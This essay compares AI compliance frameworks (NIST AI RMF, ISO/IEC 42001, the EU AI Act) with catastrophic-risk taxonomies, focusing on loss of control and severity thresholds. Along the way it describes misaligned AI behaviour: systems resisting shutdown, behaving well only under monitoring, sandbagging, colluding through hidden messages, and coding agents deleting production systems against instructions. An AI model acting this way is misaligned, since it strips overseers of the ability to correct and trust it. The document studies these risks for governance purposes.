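# How compliance frameworks and catastrophic-risk lists sort the risks of AI, and what falls between them

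## Two ways of sorting AI risks

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and reducing the rest. Most organisations use a compliance framework, which is a law, standard or official guide for identifying, documenting and reducing AI risks. Somebody can then check whether the organisation has followed it. The best known are the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the European Union's AI Act. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model, for example, will mostly encounter AI risk through such documents.

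Researchers and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, using the most computing power) have drawn up lists of ways AI could cause mass death or comparable damage, or escape human control. Some newer laws start from the same concerns. These lists and laws sort risks differently from compliance frameworks, and a risk with an obvious place in one approach may have no place in the other.

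Compliance frameworks mostly sort risks by the interest at stake, under headings such as privacy and discrimination, or by what the system is for. The EU AI Act, for example, applies its detailed product requirements to *high-risk systems*, meaning AI in a listed product or use, such as medical devices or hiring. Catastrophic-risk lists sort risks by how AI might end up killing a great many people or become impossible to correct.

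An AI agent that screens job applications for a large employer, with access to the company's email and permission to run code, could pass an inspection as a hiring tool and fail one for catastrophic risk, or the reverse. The first inspection covers whether the agent turns down women more often than equally qualified men, and whether it leaks applicants' data. The second depends little on the agent's job. It covers whether the underlying model could help a user culture a pathogen, break into other machines, or keep running after an administrator tries to stop it.

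Both approaches have merit. Unfair treatment and leaked data have already harmed people, so regulators can point to evidence. Catastrophic scenarios are less detailed. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers mostly describe the risk of extinction in vague terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems would cause it. But a general-purpose AI model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, has no single use to sort by. Its worst outcomes may fall under none of the uses a regulator listed.

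### What a category does

How risks are sorted matters because organisations assign work by category. Testing is the clearest example. Frontier developers' safety frameworks generally call for tests of certain capabilities. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies three kinds of threat on which there is consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour. A developer that follows this consensus will have tests for those three and staff to run them, but someone will first have to argue for including any other risk.

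Reporting works similarly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models classes loss of control as a *systemic risk*, the AI Act's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. That classification creates a duty to assess and mitigate it.

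How a risk is classified also affects the cost of addressing it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) proposes different remedies for different categories of risk. For malicious use, it recommends restricting access to the most dangerous models and making developers legally liable for the damage their systems cause. For accidents inside AI companies, it recommends audits, several layers of defence and better information security, which a company would normally pay for itself. A stolen model falls under both categories, because the paper treats the theft as an organisational failing and whatever the thief then does with the model as malicious use.

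*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers can use its 24 subdomains as a checklist at design reviews and to decide where resources go, and that auditors can build their protocols around its seven domains. This is sensible advice, but people using a checklist tend to stop looking for risks when they reach the end of it.

### Three lists

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause, and arrive at four:

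- **Malicious use**, where somebody intends the harm. Their examples include engineered pandemics, the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, and mass surveillance.
- **AI race**, where competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them, although the outcome is in nobody's interest.
- **Organisational risks**, meaning accidents of the kind that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle. A developer might leak a model by mistake, or suppress its own staff's concerns.
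- **Rogue AIs**, where the cause lies inside the system. It may pursue a flawed objective to an extreme, drift towards new goals, seek power, or deceive the people overseeing it.

This arrangement helps show where to intervene, but it is less useful to someone who starts from a particular harm. A large cyberattack, for example, could come from a criminal, an arms race between states, or a system acting on its own.

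The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a similar structure. It is a review of the science, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it sorts risks into three categories and eight sections. Malicious use covers criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions covers unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy. The report lists competition between developers, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as a separate source of risk, among the difficulties of managing risk.

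The 2026 edition is narrower than the 2025 one, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impact. Bengio and colleagues limited the new edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capability and left the broader concerns to other assessments, including one by a United Nations panel. Even a general scientific review has therefore moved towards the catastrophic-risk side of the division, though only partly, since it still covers job losses and unreliable chatbots.

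The word "systemic" can confuse readers who come from the law. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks that result from the widespread use of AI across society, which would include mass unemployment but not a bioweapon. The EU's Code of Practice uses it for a list that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but not unemployment.

Slattery and colleagues collected 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, extracted 1,725 risks from them, and sorted the risks both by cause and by domain. They classified causes by whether a human or an AI system brings about the risk, whether this is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The seven domains cover biased or toxic output, breaches of privacy and security, false information, deliberate misuse, unhealthy reliance on AI, damage to society, the economy or the environment, and unsafe or unreliable behaviour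 by the AI systems themselves. Of the three lists, only this one covers both privacy and biosecurity.

The median document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered them all. Unfair discrimination appeared in 63% of documents, and the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2) appeared in 60%. These percentages measure how often a risk is mentioned, not its likelihood or severity, which Slattery and colleagues did not try to capture. Nobody outside the team has yet tested whether independent coders would sort the risks the same way.

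Three subdomains need more explanation, because later counts of what laws and tests cover use the Repository's numbering.

**7.1, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values**, appeared in 49% of documents. It concerns misaligned systems, whose behaviour conflicts with what their designers or users intended. Training can produce misalignment by accident. In *reward hacking*, a model finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task; in *goal misgeneralisation*, it learns the wrong general lesson from its training examples. A misaligned system might then resist shutdown, or behave well only while people are monitoring it.

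**7.2, AI possessing dangerous capabilities**, appeared in 26%. It covers a system's ability to deceive and persuade people, attack computers, help develop weapons, build further AI, recognise when it is being tested, and copy itself elsewhere, whoever or whatever directs it. A terrorist or a misaligned system could exploit these abilities, so 7.2 contributes to the risks in both the misuse categories and 7.1.

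**Multi-agent risks (7.6)** appeared in only 7%. Agents that are safe individually can do damage together, and Slattery and colleagues distinguish three ways this can happen. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate. In one experiment, driving models, some trained on American conventions for yielding to emergency vehicles and others on Indian ones, blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, although all were trying to clear a path. Agents with different goals may come into conflict. Agents may also collude, for instance by hiding messages in ordinary text where an equally capable monitoring system does not detect them.

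None of the 24 subdomains is called "loss of control". The topic is split between 7.1 and 7.2, and gradual loss of control is closer to 5.2, loss of human agency and autonomy (34%). Any single Repository figure therefore reflects only part of the coverage of loss of control.

### Loss of control and its degrees

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, interrupt or shut down an AI system. Most people would agree on that much, but they disagree about how bad and how lasting the situation has to be to count.

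The EU's Code of Practice describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and does not require the loss to be permanent. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Their main discussion covers only *active* loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight. They deal with *passive* loss of control, in which people come to rely too heavily on AI, partly under the topic of human autonomy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes both kinds in one definition.

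*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a more mechanical test for AI agents. An agent's run counts as loss of control if the agent takes an action its operator has not authorised in that situation, the action changes something observable in the outside world, and no safeguard interrupts the change. Considering an unauthorised action does not count, and neither does an attempt that the system blocks. An auditor could apply the test from records, without judging what the model was trying to do. But the test has no minimum severity, so an unauthorised change to one file would count as loss of control.

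Two real cases show how much these definitions differ. In 2025 a coding system deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. Under *The Missing Boundary* this is plainly loss of control. Under the EU wording, read literally, it arguably is too, since the user could not reliably direct the system. Under the definition that Bengio and colleagues use it is not, because regaining control was easy. In the second case, described in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Whether that passes the authorisation test depends on what permissions the operator had given the agent. A policy practitioner interviewed for the paper called the concept of loss of control "poorly defined to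 date", and these cases support that view.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to estimate their economic damage. They placed those 12 on two scales: *severity*, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

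- **Deviation** is an event that does some harm and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses, a figure they took from a US government threshold for national-level cyber events and adjusted for inflation.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The other four fall here.

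On this scale the deleted database is a deviation, and Stix and colleagues prefer not to call it loss of control. They argue that the literature contains no concrete loss-of-control scenario below the $1.4 billion line. That argument is weaker than it looks. They chose works partly for their focus on future AI progress, so the absence of small present-day failures is unsurprising. They also used the same economic estimate for severity and persistence, so the two scales are in practice one. They had to leave out human disempowerment as too uncertain, because a scenario needed a calculable cost to qualify.

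The three degrees are still worth keeping for describing how serious an event was. A deviation may also matter more than the harm it caused suggests, since Stix and colleagues allow that some contained failures could be early warnings of more serious kinds.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for a system to move from the mild end to the severe one. The system needs capabilities that could defeat oversight, a propensity to use them that way, and an environment that gives it the opportunity, for example through internet access or permission to execute code. They judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, but their evidence dates from before December 2025 and so does not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems during testing. They also report deep disagreement among experts, some of whom find extinction plausible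 while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

The word "catastrophic" has no agreed threshold either. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to devastating consequences for vast numbers of people but give no figure. Chin suggests several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of experts by Saeri (2026), set the threshold at more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. California's SB 53 sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

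The survey's threshold for a catastrophe is 20,000 times as many deaths as SB 53's. An attack on a hospital network that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall far below the survey's threshold. A statement such as "this law covers catastrophic risk" therefore means little without the threshold. A low threshold helps companies plan, since they can picture an accident that kills 50 people, but it can also fill the category with events that ordinary safety law already handles.

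### Six risks and four questions

A fair comparison of frameworks has to check each one against the same risks, and six are enough. Frontier developers already test for three of them in some form: help with CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattack, and loss of control. The other three appear in the research lists but are not an established part of the industry's consensus. The first is harmful interaction among AI agents. The second is extreme concentration of power, in which a small group uses AI to gain irreversible control over everyone else. The third is gradual loss of human influence, in which people and institutions hand decisions to AI step by step until they no longer control the outcome.

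The three lists file these six in different places:

| Risk | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Slattery and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Malicious use | Malicious use (biological and chemical) | 4.2, 7.2 |
| Large-scale cyberattack | AI race (cyberwarfare) | Malicious use | 4.2, 7.2 |
| Loss of control | Rogue AIs | Malfunctions | 7.1, 7.2 |
| Harmful interaction among agents | No category of its own | Brief mention under reliability | 7.6 |
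| Extreme concentration of power | Malicious use | No section of its own | 6.1 |
| Gradual loss of human influence | AI race | Systemic risks (human autonomy) | 5.2 |

The top half of the table is fairly settled. Even specialists in catastrophic risk disagree about whether the subjects in the bottom half deserve headings, so a law or standard may omit one because its drafters had little to copy from, not necessarily because they overlooked it.

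Finding a risk's name in a document is only a start. Four questions bring out what the document does about it:

1. Does it name the risk?
2. Does a duty attach, so that somebody has to test for the risk, reduce it or report it?
3. Does that duty apply during testing and internal use, before any customer has the system?
4. Does it apply before harm occurs?

The Repository shows why the first two questions have to be kept separate, because it lists 24 kinds of risk but imposes no requirements on anyone.

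The third question matters because AI can pose risks before release, though people tend to picture them as starting afterward. Of the risks that Slattery and colleagues coded by timing, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both or are unclear. But a developer's own network can meet every condition on the list for loss of control, including a capable model with permission to run code. Casper and Mindermann add that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, even in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to verify the oversight itself.

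On the fourth question, waiting is defensible. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. For most harms, a regulator can learn from the first accidents and tighten the rules. That approach fails for an irreversible loss of control, and it also discards information from near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, if an agent breaks out of a test and damages nothing, a rule that applies only after harm does not require the developer to report it.

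## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

In a 2020 law on AI research, Congress told NIST to write a guide to AI risk, which NIST published in 2023 as the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The framework is voluntary, and NIST meant it for organisations of every size and sector, whatever they use AI for. The answer to the second of the four questions, whether a duty attaches, is therefore no for every risk in the framework, unless a law, a contract or the company's own board adds one.

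The framework defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. It groups harms into those to people, organisations and ecosystems. *Framing AI risks*, a summary of NIST's diagram of these harms, gives examples ranging from a person's civil liberties to the global financial system and the natural environment. These categories are broad enough to cover almost any catastrophe, but they don't describe how one might happen.

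NIST then lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. It should be:

- accurate and dependable in the use it was built for
- safe
- protected against attack, and able to recover from unexpected events
- open to scrutiny, with somebody answerable for the results
- understandable, both in how it works and in what its output means
- careful with personal information
- fair, with harmful bias kept in check

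Loss of control would most naturally belong under "safe". NIST uses an international standard's definition, which says that a system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Its safety advice includes real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system that departs from its expected behaviour, but does not cover a system that might interfere with the shutdown.

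### One risk through the four functions

The core of the framework is four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which NIST divides into 72 desired outcomes. NIST stresses that the outcomes are not a checklist, and users can pick the ones that suit them. Suppose the employer with the hiring agent from the previous section wants to address the risk that the agent rejects women more often than equally qualified men.

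**Govern** covers the organisation itself. The employer adds the agent to an inventory of its AI systems, makes executives responsible for decisions about its risks, and decides who oversees the agent. It also decides how much risk it will tolerate, for which NIST supplies no figure. It might require that the selection rates for men and women differ by no more than a few percentage points.

In **Map**, staff write down what the agent is for, whom it affects and which laws apply. They use experience with similar systems and public incident reports to estimate how likely discrimination is and how much damage it would do. The employer should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

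**Measure** covers testing. The framework's one line on this calls for evaluating fairness and bias and recording the results. NIST's later guidance on generative AI suggests metrics such as demographic parity (whether the agent selects men and women at the same rate) and equalised odds (whether it makes mistakes about them at the same rate). People who did not build the system should take part in the assessment, and applicants should have a way to appeal.

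In the **Manage** function, the employer decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. The employer also documents whatever risk remains, keeps monitoring the agent, and has a way to switch it off.

At the end, a reviewer can compare the measured gap with the employer's limit. The process works well here because discrimination is a familiar problem, with existing metrics and a record of past cases. The law also often supplies a limit if the employer has none.

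### The twelve risks of generative AI

A *profile* applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, 2024) lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse and suggests actions to address them.

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
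| Confabulation | False content that a system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks of personal data, and correct guesses about people from scattered information |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and emissions from training and running models |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Discrimination, uneven performance across groups and languages, and overly uniform output |
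| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance on a system, emotional entanglement with it, or unreasonable aversion to it |
| Information integrity | Misinformation and disinformation at scale |
| Information security | Easier hacking with AI's help, and attacks on AI systems themselves |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and intimate images of adults without their consent |
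| Value chain and component integration | Badly vetted data, models or software from other suppliers |

Two of the six risks in this comparison are on the list. CBRN has its own entry, and cyberattack comes under information security. For both, NIST suggests that developers write a test plan and a response policy before they develop highly capable models, which is early for a compliance framework, and then test periodically.

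The twelve risks do not include loss of control. The nearest entries are human-AI configuration, which concerns people who trust a system too much, and information security, where one suggested action includes "autonomous agents" in a long list of threats to assess. An appendix mentions that acceptable-use policies can help reduce misalignment between systems and users. None of these passages describes a system that acts against its operator's instructions and resists correction.

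NIST deliberately left loss of control out of the Profile. It limited the document to risks with an existing base of evidence and set aside "speculative risks" that more advanced systems might bring, though it said that later versions could add some. This rule is reasonable for a guide that thousands of ordinary businesses might use, but NIST applied it unevenly. It included CBRN risks because of what might happen, and did not do the same for loss of control. In the CBRN entry, NIST cites research in which language models gave minimal help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, and concedes that some of the capabilities it describes were beyond the tools of the time.

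The way NIST gathered advice also shaped the contents. Its public working group concentrated on four subjects: governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure, and *content provenance* (tracing where a piece of text or an image came from). More than two dozen of the suggested actions deal with provenance, so a company worried about deepfakes will find many steps it can take. A company worried about an agent that evades its monitors will have to work out most of the steps itself.

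### Who decides to stop

One passage in the 2023 framework sounds much stricter than the rest. NIST writes that when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. Its examples of unacceptable risk are cases where significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present".

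On its face, the passage satisfies the third and fourth questions, because it covers development as well as release and a catastrophic risk can be present long before anybody is hurt. A frontier developer that took the passage literally might have to halt work on a model because of the harm someone could do with it.

But NIST does not define "catastrophic". A developer could choose the low threshold in California's SB 53, the far higher one in Saeri's expert survey, or something else. "Present" is equally vague, since it could mean that a dangerous capability exists or that somebody is likely to use it.

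The passage also sits in the introductory part of the framework, outside the 72 outcomes. Under the closest outcome, in Manage, the organisation only determines whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and that where no law or industry rule sets a limit, the organisation should define a reasonable one. The company building the model therefore decides what counts as catastrophic, whether the risk is present, and when it has managed the risk well enough to start again.

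The Generative AI Profile turns the passage into two tasks. NIST suggests that organisations re-evaluate their risk tolerances to account for unacceptable risks, including cases where "large-scale risks could occur", and that they devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses such a risk. The newer wording is stronger in that "could occur" is a lower threshold than "are present", but weaker in that a company can write the plan and never use it. The plan is still worth having, because a company that has already decided who can order a halt is better prepared for an emergency than one that still has to argue about it.

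The second passage is about switching systems off. One outcome under Manage calls for mechanisms, and people with assigned responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. The Profile adds four actions:

1. Prepare a communication plan that tells the people affected why the system is going offline and what they can use instead.
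2. Set up a procedure for escalating an incident to the organisation's risk management authority when specific criteria for deactivation are met.
3. Set up a procedure for fixing the problem, with a timeline.
4. Write the criteria for deactivation, in line with the organisation's risk tolerance, and review them regularly.

So the company's own risk managers make the decision, using criteria that the company wrote. This is ordinary good practice, and it would have helped in a case like the one in 2025, when a coding system deleted a production database, provided somebody noticed in time. However, NIST assumes in all four actions that the off switch works. It does not suggest testing whether a capable agent could copy itself elsewhere before being shut down, or hide the behaviour that would meet the criteria. It labels three of the actions as information security and the other as human-AI configuration,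 which are about the closest categories it has, since it has none for loss of control.

### Can a flexible framework hold any risk?

The framework's flexibility is a good answer to these criticisms. NIST designed it "to address new risks as they emerge", and it includes outcomes for tracking unanticipated risks, handling risks that are hard to measure, and recovering from previously unknown ones. A user can enter loss of control in the Map function and take it through the other three functions. A fixed list of catastrophes would have gone out of date quickly, and a small firm with a customer-service chatbot has little reason to assess the risk of human extinction in detail.

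Outside researchers have proposed additions to NIST's framework. In 2022, while NIST was still drafting it, Anthony Barrett and colleagues wrote guidance on high-consequence risks. They recommended that organisations include factors that could lead to catastrophe in their risk and impact assessments. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley later wrote a profile for general-purpose models and another for AI agents. The general-purpose profile now covers manipulation and deception, situational awareness (for example, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested) and *sandbagging*, in which a model does worse than it can on a test for hazardous capabilities. These additions fit into NIST's existing outcomes without changing the framework's structure, which supports the argument that the framework can cover such risks.

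The outcome is less encouraging for a risk that a user enters without such help. For example, the employer might write down that its hiring agent could use its code-running permission to reach other systems, and then keep running after an administrator tries to stop it.

Under Map, the employer has to estimate how likely this is. The sources NIST suggests are mainly past uses in similar settings, incident reports and outside feedback, and until recently these contained very little about loss of control. The employer probably bought the underlying model from somebody else, and NIST warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured risk.

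Under Measure, the Profile has no metric for this risk comparable to demographic parity. The framework allows the employer to leave the risk unmeasured if it properly documents that it cannot measure it. Under Manage, the employer ranks the risk by impact, likelihood and available resources, and may choose to accept it. If the employer accepts it, it has followed the whole framework without making the agent any easier to stop.

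The flexibility argument is therefore right about what the framework can contain, but much weaker as a prediction of how people will use it. A user assessing discrimination gets a named risk, suggested tests and often a legal limit, but has to supply all three when assessing loss of control.

NIST's advice on priorities could make this worse. It suggests that systems trained on sensitive personal data, or whose output affects people directly, may deserve higher priority at first. Systems that interact only with other computer systems, and whose training data is not sensitive, may deserve lower priority. That makes sense for privacy and discrimination, but an agent that writes and runs code on a developer's internal servers could land in the low-priority group even though it has much of what an agent would need to escape human control. NIST adds that such systems can have safety implications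 and that organisations should reassess them regularly.

### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 of the framework is still current. NIST's *Framing Risk*, a web edition of the framework's first chapter, carries a notice that a revision is in progress. NIST promised in the original document to hold a formal review no later than 2028.

The best-documented instruction for the revision comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to NIST, directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions would not add loss of control to the framework, but they will presumably change or remove the category under Govern that deals with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion.

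Newer NIST documents also use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence", because President Trump ordered federal agencies to make the change on 29 September 2026. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, notes that existing legal definitions remain in place for now. "SI" in a NIST title therefore means AI in general, not the systems far beyond human ability that researchers usually call superintelligence.

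NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST last changed in September 2026, lists a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. A concept note comes before a draft, so operators of power grids and water systems do not yet have a profile to follow.

Agents have received more attention, much of it from NIST's cybersecurity staff. In November NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks that target agentic systems and ways to reduce the damage, with comments open until 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting with a broader scope. Its more than 400 participants examined harms from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions" as well as attacks on AI systems. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and may create new resources for model developers.

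The document that comes closest to addressing loss of control is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and these compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that maintain human oversight. The incident can happen in development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the organisation. The document also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

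This definition is broader in some ways than the authorisation test in *The Missing Boundary*, which requires an observable change in the outside world, but narrower in that the uninstructed action must be significant. It also excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent with hidden instructions, because the agent is then following someone's instructions. It is far easier to meet than the definition Bengio and colleagues use. Most control incidents, as the agencies define them, would probably count as deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale.

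NIST, NSA and CISA tied the practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an older and separate guide. A company that relies only on the AI Risk Management Framework could easily miss these practices.

### The six risks

The table applies the remaining three questions to the 2023 framework, the Generative AI Profile and the October 2026 practices together. It leaves out the question about duties, because all three documents are voluntary.

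| Risk | Does NIST name it? | Main suggestion | Before release? | Before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Yes, in the Profile | Plan tests before developing highly capable models | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale cyberattack | Yes, under information security | The same test plan | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Only in the 2026 practices, as "control incidents" | Build ways to contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly | Yes | Yes, including near misses |
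| Harmful interaction among agents | In passing | Limit communication between agents (2026 practices) | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme concentration of power | No | None | No | No |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Only as over-reliance by individual users | Monitor how people and AI systems work together | Partly | Partly |

NIST is unlikely to fill the last two rows just by revising a list. Over-reliance, as NIST describes it, happens between a person and a system, for example when a doctor acts on a false summary of a patient's records. A company can check its own offices for this, but those checks won't show whether a whole profession or government has handed its decisions over to AI.

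The framework has even more difficulty addressing concentration of power, because it leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. A company on its way to irreversible control over everyone else would itself decide whether that risk was acceptable.

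## ISO/IEC 42001 certification beside a company's own catastrophic-risk policy

NIST does not certify organisations that follow its framework, so a supplier has little to show a customer who asks how it manages AI risk. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meets that need. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records that an organisation uses to run its AI work. An outside certifier audits that system, and the certificate covers the system rather than individual AI models.

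The standard has the same layout as ISO's older standards for quality management and information security, so a company already certified to one of those can reuse much of its paperwork. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) adopted the text unchanged, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* lists a 2026 Slovenian edition with the "EN" prefix of a European standard.

### What the organisation decides for itself

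The organisation first chooses the scope of its management system. A software company might include everything it builds or only one product, and the certificate is valid only within that boundary. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements*, a consultancy's guide, then describes three tasks under clause 6.1:

- **Risk assessment (6.1.2).** The organisation needs a consistent, documented way to find out what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious it would be, and decide which risks need action.
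- **Risk treatment (6.1.3).** It chooses controls, compares them with the list in Annex A, adds any that are missing, and gets management to approve the plan.
- **Impact assessment (6.1.4).** It documents how the system could affect people and society, through use or misuse, and takes the results into account when managing risk.

According to *AI risk management*, a guide by the compliance vendor ISMS.online, companies often confuse risk assessment with impact assessment. A risk assessment mainly covers the organisation's own exposure, which it judges against its own criteria, while an impact assessment covers the effects on everybody else. The employer with the hiring agent would use its risk assessment to record the chance of a discrimination lawsuit and its impact assessment to record the effect on the women it wrongly turned down.

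A catastrophe fits most naturally in the impact assessment, since nearly all of its victims would be people outside the organisation. But the organisation decides which effects on society to examine and how bad an effect must be before it changes the plan. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* says that the standard leaves the meaning of "high" or "unacceptable" risk to context, contract or law. NIST's framework gives organisations the same freedom. NIST's mapping of its framework to ISO/IEC 42001 pairs the outcome on the organisation's risk tolerance with the clauses on risk assessment and treatment.

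Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine objectives. These cover AI policies, internal roles, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for outsiders, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The controls are grouped by organisational task rather than by the interest at stake or the way a catastrophe could happen. An organisation can leave out a control if it records a reason. The controls on monitoring and event logs are useful for addressing loss of control over an AI system, but no control covers whether an agent would resist being switched off.

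Annex C is an optional catalogue of risk sources. These include a lack of explainability and model drift, in which a system becomes less accurate as the world comes to differ from its training data. The source closest to loss of control is the level of automation, which at least gives an organisation a reason to ask how much an agent does without a person checking, though it can answer without considering sabotage, deception or escape.

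A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on managing AI risks. *AI Cards* (2024) points out that this standard defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, without mentioning harm to individuals. The paper also reports that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found both standards insufficient to meet the EU AI Act's requirements.

### What an auditor checks

Most of the evidence is in the risk register. CertPro's *ISO 42001 Risk Management*, another vendor's guide, recommends that each entry describe a specific risk in a named AI system, with likelihood and impact scores, the reasons for them, existing controls and an owner. Auditors check whether the entries are credible and whether every control the company selected traces back to a risk. They also expect senior managers to review the register and the company to update it after incidents or significant changes to a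 system.

A certification audit can catch negligence. A company that lists a serious risk without assigning it an owner, or writes a monitoring procedure that nobody follows, should have trouble getting its certificate. An auditor can also question a risk score that looks absurd. But the auditor does not ordinarily estimate the chance of disaster independently, decide how much risk the public should bear, or test whether a model can help make a pathogen.

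In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) argue that frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 give little guidance on turning a named risk into a test with a measured result. They work for Eticas, which sells AI audits, so they stand to gain from pointing out this gap, but their example is good. They cite published results on whether an older version of GPT-4 would reveal an email address that someone had entered earlier. The model revealed the address in 0% of trials when shown no examples of such a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three.

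Eticas converts those rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model on the worst of them, which gives it an E, the lowest grade. A company that had run only the first test could honestly write "tested, no leaks found" in its register, and an auditor might see no reason to object.

### A rare catastrophe on a five-by-five matrix

The standard prescribes no scoring method. Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The illustrative figures below compare customer complaints about a product with a catastrophe the product might cause.

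| | Complaints | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 |
| Severity score | 2 | 5 |
| **Matrix score** | **10** | **5** |
| Events per year | 50 | 0.001 (a 0.1% chance) |
| Cost per event | $20,000 | $50 billion |
| **Expected yearly cost to society** | **$1 million** | **$50 million** |
| **Expected yearly cost to a firm worth $5 billion** | **$1 million** | **$5 million** |

The matrix scores the complaints twice as high as the catastrophe, although their expected cost to society is one-fiftieth as much, because its scales compress large differences. Complaints happen 50,000 times as often as the catastrophe, but their likelihood scores differ only by 5 to 1. The catastrophe costs 2.5 million times as much as a complaint, but their severity scores differ only by 5 to 2.

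The scales lose even more information at their ends. A one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-million chance both score 1 for likelihood. If the top severity box starts at $100 million, a large fraud and an engineered pandemic both score 5 for severity. Staff who fill in the register may also give an event a 1 for likelihood simply because it has never happened.

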